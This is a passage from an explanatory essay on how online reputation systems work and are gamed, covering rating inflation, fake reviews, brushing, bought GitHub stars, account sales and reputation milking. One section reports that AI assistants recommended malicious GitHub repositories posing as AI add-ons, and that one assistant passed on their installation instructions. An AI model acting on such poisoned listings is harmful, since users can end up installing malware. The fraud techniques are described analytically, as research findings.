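Nosko and Tadelis proposed counting missing ratings against the seller. If a seller makes 100 sales and receives 60 positive ratings, one negative rating and no response from the other 39 buyers, the usual score divides 60 by 61 and gives 98%. Their measure, *effective percent positive*, divides 60 by all 100 sales and gives 60%. A rival with 80 positive ratings and one negative, also from 100 sales, would score 99% on the usual measure and 80% on theirs. Buyers were more likely to return to eBay after dealing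 with sellers who scored higher on this measure. Buyers also returned more often in an experiment that moved such sellers up the search results.

The measure works only while sellers have no reason to chase responses. If sellers knew that a missing rating counted against them, they could press every buyer for one, and the number of responses would then be a weaker sign of buyer satisfaction.

Ratings also deter carelessness less when unhappy buyers stay silent. In the earlier example based on Bakos and Dellarocas's model, every unhappy buyer leaves a negative rating, and ratings keep sellers careful if a good item is worth at least 1.6 times the cost of care. If only one in four unhappy buyers leaves one and the site counts silence as satisfaction, the item has to be worth four times as much, or about 6.6 times the cost of care.

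### Retaliation and rating inflation

Fear of retaliation is one reason people don't report bad experiences. Until 2008, an eBay seller who received a negative rating could give the buyer one in return. eBay then stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, and the overall quality of the marketplace improved. Other sites, including Airbnb, hide each side's rating until both have submitted theirs, so neither can retaliate. On Airbnb this reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%.

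*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of workers receiving a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Better work might have explained the rise, so the researchers looked for other signs of employer satisfaction.

For a time the platform also asked employers for a private rating, which it did not show to anyone else in the market. Average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars in public. Almost no employers rated a worker well in private and badly in public.

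The written comments were also evidence of inflation. Employers who called a worker's output "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from early comments, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become somewhat warmer, but more than half of the rise in ratings was inflation.

This market already hid each side's rating until both had submitted one, so employers did not have to fear a bad rating in return. They might still have worried that an angry worker would complain or stop cooperating. Filippas and colleagues tested this using a policy change. After collecting private ratings for ten months, the platform began showing future employers each worker's average, updated in batches so that workers usually could not tell who had given which rating. If employers had feared only retaliation, their private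 ratings should have stayed the same. Instead the ratings began rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers seem to have inflated their ratings largely to avoid damaging workers' prospects.

This kindness reinforces itself, because as high ratings become normal, a three-star rating does more damage and employers become more reluctant to give one. Filippas and colleagues see a tension between ratings that have consequences and ratings that are informative. The problem also affects Christiano's protocol, described earlier. Its guarantee covers only groups whose members report truthfully, and many employers in this market lied even though they had no financial reason to.

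### When nearly everyone has a perfect score

Rating inflation makes a good rating less useful. Suppose half of the workers in a market are good and half are poor. At first, good workers earn five stars on 55% of their jobs and poor workers on 11%, or 33% overall. A worker with one five-star rating then has an 83% chance of being good. Later, the figures rise to 95% and 75%, or 85% overall. A worker with the same rating now has only a 56% chance of being good, compared with 50% for a worker chosen at random.

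In this example, the chance that a rating below five stars belongs to a poor worker also rises, from 66% to 83%. Most of the information then comes from the few bad ratings, which people are most reluctant to give.

More ratings per account help buyers tell sellers apart, but slowly when bad ratings are rare. If some sellers get negative ratings from 1% of buyers and others from 3%, then after 50 ratings 61% of the first group and 22% of the second will still have a perfect record. A buyer choosing between two sellers with perfect records of that length could easily pick the worse one.

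A platform can widen the spread of scores, for example by ranking sellers against one another or by using evidence that nobody has to volunteer, such as refunds and repeat purchases. It can also replace people's opinions of one another with a count of what each account has done.

### Granting power in steps

The English Wikipedia lets people without accounts edit most pages, but administrators can close a page to newer editors if it attracts vandalism or bitter disputes. The basic level of protection requires an account at least four days old with at least 10 edits. A stricter level, used for subjects such as the Arab–Israeli conflict, requires 30 days and 500 edits.

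The age and edit conditions work differently against someone with many accounts. An attacker can open 1,000 accounts on the same day, and 30 days later all of them are old enough. Waiting takes no more work for 1,000 accounts than for one, just as Douceur's attacker could reuse the same hardware when tests did not overlap. But the attacker has to make edits separately on each account. At 30 seconds each, 500 edits take a little over four hours, so 1,000 accounts would need more than 4,000 hours of work or a program to make the edits.

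The count is also a poor measure of quality, because 500 corrected commas qualify an editor as readily as 500 researched paragraphs. Wikipedia administrators may therefore withdraw the higher status from an editor who reached it through trivial edits, and they can still block a qualified editor who misbehaves. The threshold mainly slows attackers and leaves administrators with fewer accounts to watch.

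Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has a longer series of privileges, which users unlock with points based on other users' votes. On its long-standing scale, an answer's author earns 10 points for each upvote and 15 if the asker accepts the answer. Users can edit other people's posts without review at 2,000 points, vote to close questions at 3,000, and use some moderation tools at 10,000.

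Reaching 2,000 points takes around 200 upvotes from other users, which are much harder to produce alone than 500 small edits. Fake accounts could supply those votes, so the scheme depends on the site's ability to detect voting rings. It also grants moderation powers for skill at answering questions. Someone who wrote a popular answer about sorting lists continues to earn points from it for years, but those points are weak evidence that the author can judge which questions to close.

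### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, is meant to measure judgement more directly. Contributors write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other contributors rate them as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note to the public only if enough contributors who usually disagree rate it as helpful.

New contributors to Community Notes on X can only rate notes. They gain points when their rating matches the verdict the note later receives, and lose points when it does not. With 5 points they can write notes, but X removes that right from people whose notes too often prove unhelpful. As in Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, contributors earn influence by being right before the outcome is known. Community Notes is less demanding than the limiter, because agreeing with an obvious verdict earns as much credit as agreeing with one that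 was hard to predict.

The verdict itself comes from a statistical model. X publishes the code, and the basic version predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

rating = m + g + h + (v × w).

Here *m* is the average across all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater usually is, and *v* is the rater's viewpoint, inferred from past ratings. The note has a viewpoint *w* and a helpfulness score *h*. All these values are fitted to match the ratings as closely as possible. If people like a note because it suits their side, their approval affects *w* instead of *h*. Only approval that viewpoint does not explain raises *h*, and X shows the note if *h* reaches about 0.40.

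Suppose *m* is 0.4 and raters are of average generosity. They fall into two camps, with 900 raters at viewpoint +1 and 100 at viewpoint −1. This table leaves out some corrections that the real calculation makes.

| | First camp rates it helpful | Second camp rates it helpful | Share of all raters | Helpfulness score (h) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.10 | No |
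| Note with broad support | 90% | 80% | 89% | 0.45 | Yes |

The partisan note has slightly more supporters, but its score is far too low. Adding another thousand accounts to the first camp would not help it, so an attacker gains little by using many accounts that all vote the same way.

The rule is weaker against an attacker who wants to block a note. Suppose 20 fake accounts have behaved like members of the smaller camp for long enough that the model places them there. If they all rate the second note unhelpful, support in that camp falls from 80% (80 of 100) to 67% (80 of 120). The note's score drops to 0.38, and X does not show it. These accounts are about 2% of the raters. If the note never receives a verdict, they lose no points and can do the same again. An attacker who wants to get a bad note published would need accounts that the model places in both camps, which takes more preparation.

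X combines the record with a modest identity check. A contributor's account must be at least six months old and have a verified phone number that no other contributor uses. People can buy extra phone numbers, but the check makes 20 accounts cost more than 20 email addresses would. The record then determines how much each account can do.

### The price for honest newcomers

Every threshold keeps out some people who would have done good work. Friedman and Resnick used a model to calculate the loss from making newcomers accept worse treatment until they have earned a reputation. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, measured the loss from a much lighter requirement, that people have an account.

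Hill and Shaw studied 136 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, now Fandom, on subjects such as video games and television series. Each had let anyone edit without an account and then, on a particular day, began requiring one. Contributors did not have to prove their identity and could still choose any pseudonym. Hill and Shaw compared the weeks just before and after the change, adjusting for each wiki's trend. The table gives their estimates for a typical wiki.

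| Per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts contributing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that others later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that others let stand | 617 | 409 | −34% |

The requirement reduced bad edits, as intended, but it also prevented about six good edits for every bad one (208 and 34 a week). A wiki would benefit overall only if a typical bad edit did more harm than six typical good edits did good. That may be true of a page about a living person, where one false accusation can do lasting damage, but it is less likely to be true of a guide to a video game. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because the data leave out pages that administrators deleted entirely, some of which contained only spam.

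Creating an account takes a minute or so and fixing a comma takes a few seconds, so people who notice a small mistake in passing may not bother to fix it if they have to register first. Hill and Shaw point out that many newcomers begin with such small tasks before they have decided to join. The number of new accounts rose on average, but it fell on 73 wikis and rose on only 60, so large increases on a minority of wikis may account for the gain.

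Among established editors, who had already contributed with an account, edits that others let stand also fell by about 37%, although the new rule added no requirements for them. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that contributions from passers-by prompt established editors to respond, by correcting or expanding a new paragraph. Theories of reputation usually assume that an honest newcomer's loss falls only on the newcomer, but here it also affected established editors.

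The study has limits. Administrators chose to require accounts, perhaps because their wikis had more trouble than others, and the estimates cover only the first weeks after the change. The effects also varied, with edits that others let stand falling on 86 wikis and rising on 50. Still, the result supports Wikipedia's approach of keeping most pages open and imposing thresholds where there is trouble. Wikipedia has kept this approach despite repeated proposals to exclude unregistered editors, who commit as much as 97% of its vandalism.

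### A cap that ignores the record

arXiv, the largest server for research papers that have not yet gone through peer review, took a different course in October 2026. It limited every submitter to two new papers a month, regardless of what they had submitted before. A professor with 30 years of sound papers now has the same allowance as someone submitting for the first time.

arXiv had previously dealt with excess case by case. Kat Boboris explained in arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that volunteer moderators restricted people who went well beyond it. AI tools have made that limit hard to identify. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris called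 the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

The cap covers all subjects together and includes rejected papers (theHigherGeometer, 2026), so a worthless paper uses up half of the submitter's allowance for that month. Papers that a co-author submits do not count. On the blog In the Dark, telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns. A group that writes ten papers a month needs only five members to submit them.

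Submissions to arXiv continued to rise, reaching a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. The cap did not bring the total down, but it may have slowed growth, which had been a little under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to tell, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

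The total also suggests why the cap has limited effect. With a limit of two papers each, 42,152 submissions require at least 21,076 submitters. A cap per person can stop a few people from flooding the server, but it does little when many people each submit slightly more than before.

arXiv could instead let the allowance grow with a submitter's record, as an influence limiter does. The difficulty is deciding what should count as a good record. Moderators do not review papers in depth, so a paper can pass moderation and still be worth little, and someone who produces such papers with AI would soon have a long list of them. A flat cap leaves nothing to gain by building up a record of that kind. It also spares moderators from judging anyone's past work, at the expense of honest researchers who write more than two papers a month and have no co-author to submit the rest.

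arXiv does use past conduct to punish. In July 2026 it made clear that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. This catches careless authors and misses those who tidy up an empty paper before sending it in. arXiv can also ask a particular author to submit even less than the cap allows, so for now a record on arXiv can lower a person's allowance but not raise it.

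## How are good records faked or bought?

A record is evidence of good conduct only if the conduct took place. Sellers can invent sales, pay people to praise them, or buy an account whose record somebody else earned. Fake records also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a seller who started again under a new name lost 300. If that seller can buy a convincing record for 100, starting again costs only 100, and the record no longer deters a fraud that brings in 200. A genuine record therefore can't deter a fraud that brings in more than a fake record costs.

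### Paid reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Recruits bought the product at the normal price and gave it five stars, and the seller then refunded them through PayPal. Some sellers added a commission averaging about $6.

A fake review costs the seller much less than the product's price, because most of the recruit's payment comes back to the seller. Suppose a product sells for $25, costs $7 to make and ship, and Amazon keeps $3.75. The seller receives $21.25 from Amazon, refunds the recruit $25 and gives up a product that cost $7. The review therefore costs $10.75, or about $17 with a commission. An ordinary sale earns $14.25, so the review pays for itself if it brings in one or two extra customers.

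The reviews brought in customers. When a campaign began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the product's rating, sales and search ranking all rose. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, when the seller had already gained most of the benefit.

Sellers seem to have used fake reviews mostly to sell poor goods. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell, average ratings dropped and one-star reviews became more common, especially for new products. If the fake reviews had mainly helped good but unknown products win their first customers, as advertising might, they might have been harmless, and the ratings would have held up because real buyers liked what they got. Real reviews did correct the ratings, but they came from customers who had already paid.

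### Sham sales

A seller can also fake sales, a practice known as *brushing*. For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015), Xu, Liu and colleagues infiltrated five markets where online sellers in China hired people to place fake orders. In two months, more than 11,000 sellers posted at least 219,165 such orders, for goods nominally worth about $3.5 million. The markets took in at least $46,438 in revenue, or about 21 cents per order.

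Stores that used these markets built their reputations at least ten times faster than honest ones, and only 2.2% of them received a penalty. At that rate, a penalty would have to be about 45 times the gain to deter anyone.

Some sellers mail a cheap parcel to a stranger so that the carrier's records show a delivery, a scam known as brushing. In 2020, thousands of Americans received packets of seeds they had not ordered, and the US Department of Agriculture said it had no evidence of anything other than brushing.

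### Stars on GitHub

GitHub is the largest site where programmers publish and develop software. It organises projects into *repositories*, and any user can give a repository a star. Developers choose software partly by its stars, and some investors also consider them. A star requires no purchase, so faking one costs very little.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found sellers asking between $0.10 and $2.00 per star, usually in batches of 50 or 100, and promising delivery within hours or days. Some users avoid paying by joining exchange groups, whose members star one another's repositories. In a group of 20, each member gives and receives 19 stars. The makers of the database OceanBase once offered gifts for stars.

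He and colleagues built a detector, StarScout, and ran it on GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

- **Throwaway accounts.** An account stars one repository, does almost nothing else and goes quiet.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same repositories, with 25 or more of the group's stars reaching each repository within 30 days.

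The lockstep test works because a seller who uses the same accounts for many customers and promises quick delivery leaves a pattern that ordinary users rarely produce. To avoid detection, the seller has to use more accounts or deliver more slowly, and either makes the stars more expensive.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars as suspicious. Popular repositories also receive some fake stars, apparently because the sellers' accounts star them to look normal, so He and colleagues kept only repositories with a sudden spike of suspicious stars. That left 3.81 million stars on 18,617 repositories, from about 301,000 accounts, or about 13 each. Of the repositories that received at least 50 stars in July 2024, one in six had been part of a fake-star campaign.

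The detector cannot prove that any particular star is fake, but what happened to the repositories and accounts it flagged suggests that it is mostly right. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of similar ones. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. Judging by their names, most of the missing repositories offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and probably carried malware.

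### Do faked numbers change what people do?

Bought stars attracted few real ones. He et al. estimate that a 10% increase in fake stars in one month was associated with about 0.7% more real stars the next month, compared with 3.6% for a 10% increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. These are correlations, and careless developers may both buy stars and lose users for other reasons. A short boost is also enough for a malware distributor, since 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days.

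In 2023, Shen, Sood and Weitzel tested cause and effect directly with two field experiments that inflated the popularity of software written in the Python programming language. They published the experiments in May 2026 as *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*.

| | Stars experiment | Downloads experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 622 newly listed | 23,965 sampled at random |
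| Packages inflated | 100 | 4,823 |
| Method | Stars from acquaintances; for 25 packages, 50 bought stars as well | A script that downloaded each package 100 times |
| Typical increase | 20 stars, or 69 with bought ones | From about 20 downloads to about 100 |
| Effect on later downloads | None detected | None detected |

In the downloads experiment, the median inflated package stayed 72 to 75 downloads ahead of the others for four months. The script created roughly that gap, so the higher count does not seem to have attracted more users. Neither experiment changed how much other developers contributed to the software.

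These results are strong evidence about small manipulations of obscure packages, but weaker evidence about campaigns that buy thousands of stars. Shen and colleagues kept their manipulations small for ethical reasons and accept that larger ones might work. The experiments could rule out large effects on the typical package but not on average downloads, because a few very popular packages make the average so variable. Even a small effect could matter to a malware distributor, who may need only one careless company to install the package.

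A plausible explanation for the contrast with Amazon is that a shopper who buys a poor phone case loses $25, while a developer who adopts bad code may spend weeks removing it and so has more reason to look beyond the star count. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which planted upvotes on a news site raised later ratings for some topics but not for information technology. Paid reviews on Amazon also moved products up the search results, whereas the stars in the GitHub experiment were too few to put a package on the site's list of trending repositories.

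### Copying someone else's record

Some attackers imitate a good record instead of building one. Island, which sells a secure web browser to companies, found in *AgentBaiting* (2026) that the FakeGit campaign put about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub from about 6,600 profiles. Each profile had little more than one of these repositories on average, so GitHub gains little by banning the owner of each repository it finds.

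One profile, Naveenkm007, copied the profile of an established developer called Naveenkm07. A fake version of a popular collection of AI tools had 63 stars, while the original had more than 67,000. StarScout flags a repository only if it has at least 50 suspicious stars, and most of the star counts that Island lists are below 50. Island does not say whether the attackers bought them. The familiar name seems to have helped the attackers more than the stars did, since a hurried visitor checks that a project looks established and may not compare it with the original.

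Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. That figure may overstate the number of victims, because people can inflate download counts with a script, as Shen and colleagues did.

More than 800 of the repositories posed as add-ons for AI assistants, and directories of such add-ons listed them more than 600 times. Some directories reproduced the attackers' installation instructions. When Island asked for tools of this kind, Gemini and ChatGPT each recommended a malicious repository first. In one run, Claude Code passed on the installation instructions from a malicious repository, but in others it detected the suspicious contents and refused to recommend it. Island advises companies not to treat a directory listing as evidence that a tool is legitimate.

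### Earning credit for repairing one's own damage

Some systems have no ratings to buy because they judge people by what happens to their work. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, developed one for wikis, where anyone can edit a page. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their changes and lose it when later editors undo them.

*Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye, 2008) shows how someone with two accounts can cheat a system that rewards editors for lasting contributions. A throwaway account deletes an entire article, and the main account immediately restores it. Later editors build on the restored text, so the main account earns credit for a large and lasting contribution. The throwaway account loses reputation, but its owner has no further use for it.

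The credit depends on the size of the change and on how much closer it brought the page to what later editors kept. Suppose the article has 1,000 words and the next editor alters 20. The restoration brought the page from 1,000 words away from the next version to 20, so its quality is (1,000 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.98. The attacker receives nearly as much credit as someone who wrote the whole article, and about 20 times as much as someone who added a good 50-word paragraph.

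An administrator may notice an account that only restores deleted pages. An attacker is harder to spot if a second account adds a nonsensical paragraph for the main account to remove. The main account can also make any edit and have several fake accounts build on it. The system scores an edit using only a fixed number of later versions, so the main account keeps its credit if honest editors undo the work after that. Chatterjee and colleagues found these attacks by analysing the scoring formula, and do not report that anyone used them on Wikipedia.

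Their first defence caps the reputation an editor can gain. The system evaluates each edit against an earlier and a later version, and the edit cannot raise its author's reputation above that of either version's author. In the deletion attack, the earlier version is the blank page, whose author is a throwaway account with no reputation, so the restoration earns nothing. It also earns nothing when compared with the article before the deletion, because the text is the same.

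Under this rule alone, if everyone in a community started with zero reputation, they would all stay at zero. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore lift the cap for edits that have lasted a while without anyone judging them badly. They ran their algorithms on 100,000 articles from the French Wikipedia, with 56 million revisions, and found that the changes did not make reputation worse at predicting how long an author's future edits would last.

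The guarantee covers only the highest reputation in the attacker's group, which fake accounts can't raise without work that better-regarded authors build on. An attacker with one trusted account could still use it to approve the other accounts' edits and raise them to its own level. A site that counts trusted accounts, for instance in a vote, would need a further limit.

### Buying an account outright

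The simplest way to get a good record is to buy the account that has it. Beluri, Acharya and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, but a few very expensive accounts raised the average to about $1,700 and the total to more than $64 million.

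Steven Tadelis analysed this kind of trade among ordinary businesses in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, customers see the history attached to a firm's name but not whether the firm has changed hands. A retiring owner can sell the name, and a new owner can buy it or start afresh. Tadelis proves that people will trade names in such a market, and that good names cannot end up only with good owners. If they did, customers would trust every good name completely and pay accordingly, so bad owners would find those names worth buying too.

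This makes a record weaker evidence of what someone is like, because the person who earned it may be gone. But it can make the record a stronger deterrent. In the earlier example, a seller who plans to retire after five more sales loses only 50 by cheating. If the seller could sell the name afterwards for 300, cheating would cost 350. Tadelis made this argument in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), where a market for names gives owners near retirement as much reason to work hard as young ones. The paper also finds that able owners cannot outbid less able ones for good names.

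Fraudsters can compete with honest newcomers to buy established accounts on an online marketplace. Suppose an established name saves an honest newcomer 300, so the newcomer would pay up to that much for it. Someone who plans to take 20 prepaid orders of 40 each and vanish could pay almost 800. If there are enough such buyers, the best records go to the people who will do the most harm with them. Platforms usually forbid the sale of accounts, but they can't enforce the ban on sales they don't notice. Checking the identity of the person who opened an account doesn't help once somebody else has the password.

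### Requiring a purchase

Many sites accept ratings only from buyers, or label buyers' reviews as verified. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) measured the effect of this by comparing TripAdvisor, where anyone could review a hotel, with Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked a room through it.

They reasoned that small independent owners gain more from faking reviews than large chains, which have more to lose from a scandal, and that hotels gain by posting bad reviews of close neighbours. Independent hotels with small owners had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and hotels with a neighbour had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven extra favourable reviews compared with a chain hotel with a large owner. A typical hotel had about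 120 reviews.

Requiring a purchase therefore seems to reduce faking by making it more expensive. It does not stop a seller who can recover the purchase price, as the Amazon sellers did. That seller still pays for the goods, the platform's commission, and whatever the reviewer charges. A hotel can give away an empty room on a quiet night at little cost, although the booking site still takes its commission. Raising the commission would make fake reviews more expensive, but honest sellers would pay the higher rate on every sale.

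Requiring reviewers to buy the product works better against fake bad reviews than against fake good ones. A rival who wants to leave 30 bad reviews of a $25 product has to spend $750 and cannot ask the victim for a refund without drawing attention.

### The US rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against fake reviews in August 2024, effective that October. The rule bars businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or did not use the product. It also prohibits paying for a review on condition that it is favourable or unfavourable. It covers fake followers and views from bots or hijacked accounts too, if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake and used them to exaggerate influence for a commercial purpose. A business may still give away products in return for honest opinions, though other rules may require the reviewer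 to disclose the gift.

Under the FTC's rule on fake reviews, courts can impose a penalty for each violation, and the maximum has been $53,088 since January 2025. If a fake review earns a seller $50, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the full penalty would make it unprofitable. But prosecuting a case takes far more work than posting a review, and judgments are hard to collect. In 2019, before the rule existed, the FTC acted against Cure Encapsulations, a seller of weight-loss pills that had paid the website amazonverifiedreviews.com for reviews on Amazon. The settlement included a $12.8 million judgment, which the FTC agreed to suspend if the seller paid $50,000 and some overdue taxes.

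In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible breaches of the new rule. The letters imposed no penalties. The rule is likely to restrain American companies with reputations and assets to lose, but most of the sellers that He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio traced were in China. An American agency has the same difficulty reaching them as a buyer suing a seller abroad, so in practice the platform has to do most of the policing.

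### Scoring an account by its weakest signal

Faking one measure of reputation is usually easier than faking several at once, and faking one can lower another. Prost therefore proposes giving each account the lowest of its scores instead of their average. The idea comes from combination therapy in medicine, where the other drugs still work against a virus that resists one of them.

Suppose a system scores authors on how many endorsements they have received and how well trusted the endorsers are. Without fake accounts, an author scores 40 on endorsements and 60 on endorser trust. Each batch of fake accounts adds 3 to the first score and takes 2 from the second.

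| Batches of fake accounts | Endorsements | Endorser trust | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 10 | 70 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Every batch helps the author if the scores are averaged, but if only the lowest score counts, the author gains at most 12 and then starts to lose. An author who honestly scored 50 on both would gain nothing.

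Prost's theorem says when this works. Suppose one unit of faking method *i* changes score *j* by C_ij and costs c_i. The designer looks for weights w_j, none negative and adding up to 1, under which no method raises the weighted average by more than it costs:

Σ_j w_j C_ij ≤ c_i for every method *i*.

If such weights exist, the gain from faking under the lowest-score rule is at most the gap between the author's highest and lowest honest scores, which is 20 in the example. If none exist, some mixture of methods raises every score by more than it costs, and the gain keeps growing as the attacker does more.

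In the example, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 work, since 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. A designer who knew these weights could use them to average the scores and remove any gain from faking. With the lowest score, the designer does not need to know how much each method changes each score, which helps because attackers keep inventing new methods. But suitable weights still have to exist. A measure that anyone can raise for free without lowering another adds no protection, and a GitHub star at ten cents comes close to that. The theorem also assumes that each further unit of faking has the same effect. For more realistic scores, Prost's guarantee holds only for small amounts of faking.

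Prost simulated the rule on invented data for a scientific publishing network that has not been built. The simulated attackers used fake accounts, rings of authors who endorsed one another, or floods of generated papers. Attackers with 20 or more generated papers or bought endorsements fell by 15 to 62 points on a ranking from 0 to 100. Attackers with five generated papers still gained 1 to 3 points, because the rule has to tolerate honest authors who write a few unnoticed papers. The next table compares ways of combining the same scores.

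| How the system combines scores | Change in a newcomer's rank after 400 endorsements from fake accounts | Correlation between rank and true quality among honest authors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −62 | 0.51 |
| Average | +42 | 0.62 |
| Geometric mean | −16 | 0.57 |
| Endorsements alone | +39 | 0.56 |

The right-hand column shows the drawback of using the lowest score, which ranks honest authors less accurately than any of the alternatives because it ignores what their other scores reveal. In the simulation, about 5% of honest accounts lost at least ten points because one measure looked suspicious, and the system sent them for human review. Among honest people with unusual habits, such as reading very fast or writing for a narrow audience, 9.5% went to review, against 3.5% of others. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, also made every simulated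 attack unprofitable and treated honest authors better. Prost does not claim that the lowest score is better, since the simulated attackers followed fixed plans and did not look for the best mixture of methods.

Some of Prost's measures can also miss large rings, because they flag accounts that fall in the bottom 2% of their community. When a ring made up 5% of authors, most of its members looked normal next to one another, and the ring's members ranked 34 points above honest authors of the same quality. Adding a fixed limit on how many endorsements an author may return moved them to 27 points below those honest authors.

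A bought account is a harder case for this method. Prost expects that buying an established identity, rather than starting a new one, would raise four of the network's ten measures and lower only one, how steadily the account behaves over time. Prost has not yet simulated such purchases. A buyer who kept up the previous owner's behavior for a while might not lower even that measure.

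## How do people betray trust they have earned and then start again?

Some people earn a good record themselves, rather than buying an account that already has one, and then cheat. This fraud is called reputation milking. Fake-review detectors can't catch it because every past rating is genuine.

### Small sales, then a large one

Suppose a seller completes 100 sales of stickers at $1 each and collects 100 positive ratings. The seller then advertises a laptop for $2,000, takes the money and sends nothing. Even if the seller lost $1 on every sticker after postage, building the record cost only $100. The laptop's buyer sees a perfect score before paying, and after that buyer leaves a negative rating, the score is still 100 out of 101, or 99%.

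A site could weight each rating by the price of the sale. A seller who honoured $100 of sales and then cheated a buyer on a $2,000 laptop would then score below 5%. This protects later buyers but not the laptop buyer, because the seller's score before that sale was 100% with or without weighting. To protect the laptop buyer, the site has to compare the size of the new sale with the seller's earlier ones before allowing it.

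A seller can also mix honest and dishonest sales indefinitely. If buyers accept anyone with a score of 90%, a seller can cheat on one sale in ten and keep trading. If the nine honest sales are worth $10 each and the tenth is worth $100, more than half of the money buyers pay is lost to fraud. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (Salehi-Abari and White) traces the weakness to scoring rules that handle good and bad feedback separately, and so do not account for repeated cycles.

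Sellers can also exploit the delay before buyers know something is wrong. A seller who makes ten sales a day at $20, and whose buyers wait 14 days before complaining, can take $2,800 before the first bad rating arrives. Cutting prices during those two weeks would bring in more. No formula for combining ratings helps here, because there are no bad ratings yet.

### Simulated cheats

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested these attacks on five published reputation systems in a simulated marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random on half of their sales, and a third followed one of the attacks. Every seller charged the same price for the same product, with a 25% margin, so buyers chose by reputation alone. Buyers discovered a fraud after 14 days and always reported it truthfully.

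An honest seller in this market keeps 25 cents of every dollar, while a seller who ships nothing keeps the whole dollar. A seller who always cheats therefore needs only a quarter of an honest seller's sales to make the same profit.

The systems differed in what a buyer could learn. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers relied only on their own purchases. The Beta system pooled everyone's counts of honest and dishonest sales. In TRAVOS and in Yu and Singh's system, buyers used their own experience first and other people's reports when they had too little of their own. Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, required sellers to hold enough units of trust to cover the price of each sale. The operator set these units aside until the buyer reported, then returned them with a bonus or took them away, depending on the report.

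Honest sellers made more profit than sellers who cheated at random in every system except Tran and Cohen's. The deliberate attacks were much more profitable than random cheating. The table gives an attacker's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the last 500 of 1,000 simulated days.

| Attack | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
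| Honest on small sales, dishonest on large ones | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Honest for 45 days, dishonest for 15, then a new account | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Always dishonest, with frequent new accounts | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| All of these at once, on separate accounts | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

The 45-day attack failed against the two systems built on pooled counts because buyers soon found sellers they could trust and preferred them to unknown accounts. A cheat who came back under a new name therefore had few customers.

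Attackers who never shipped anything got around this by flooding the market. An honest seller could offer at most ten products, but attackers could advertise everything through any number of accounts. If a product has one honest seller and nine fake ones, a buyer with no other information picks the honest seller only a tenth of the time, so they rarely learn whom to trust. Even sellers who delivered every order earned three to five times as much as other honest sellers by offering the same goods under many names.

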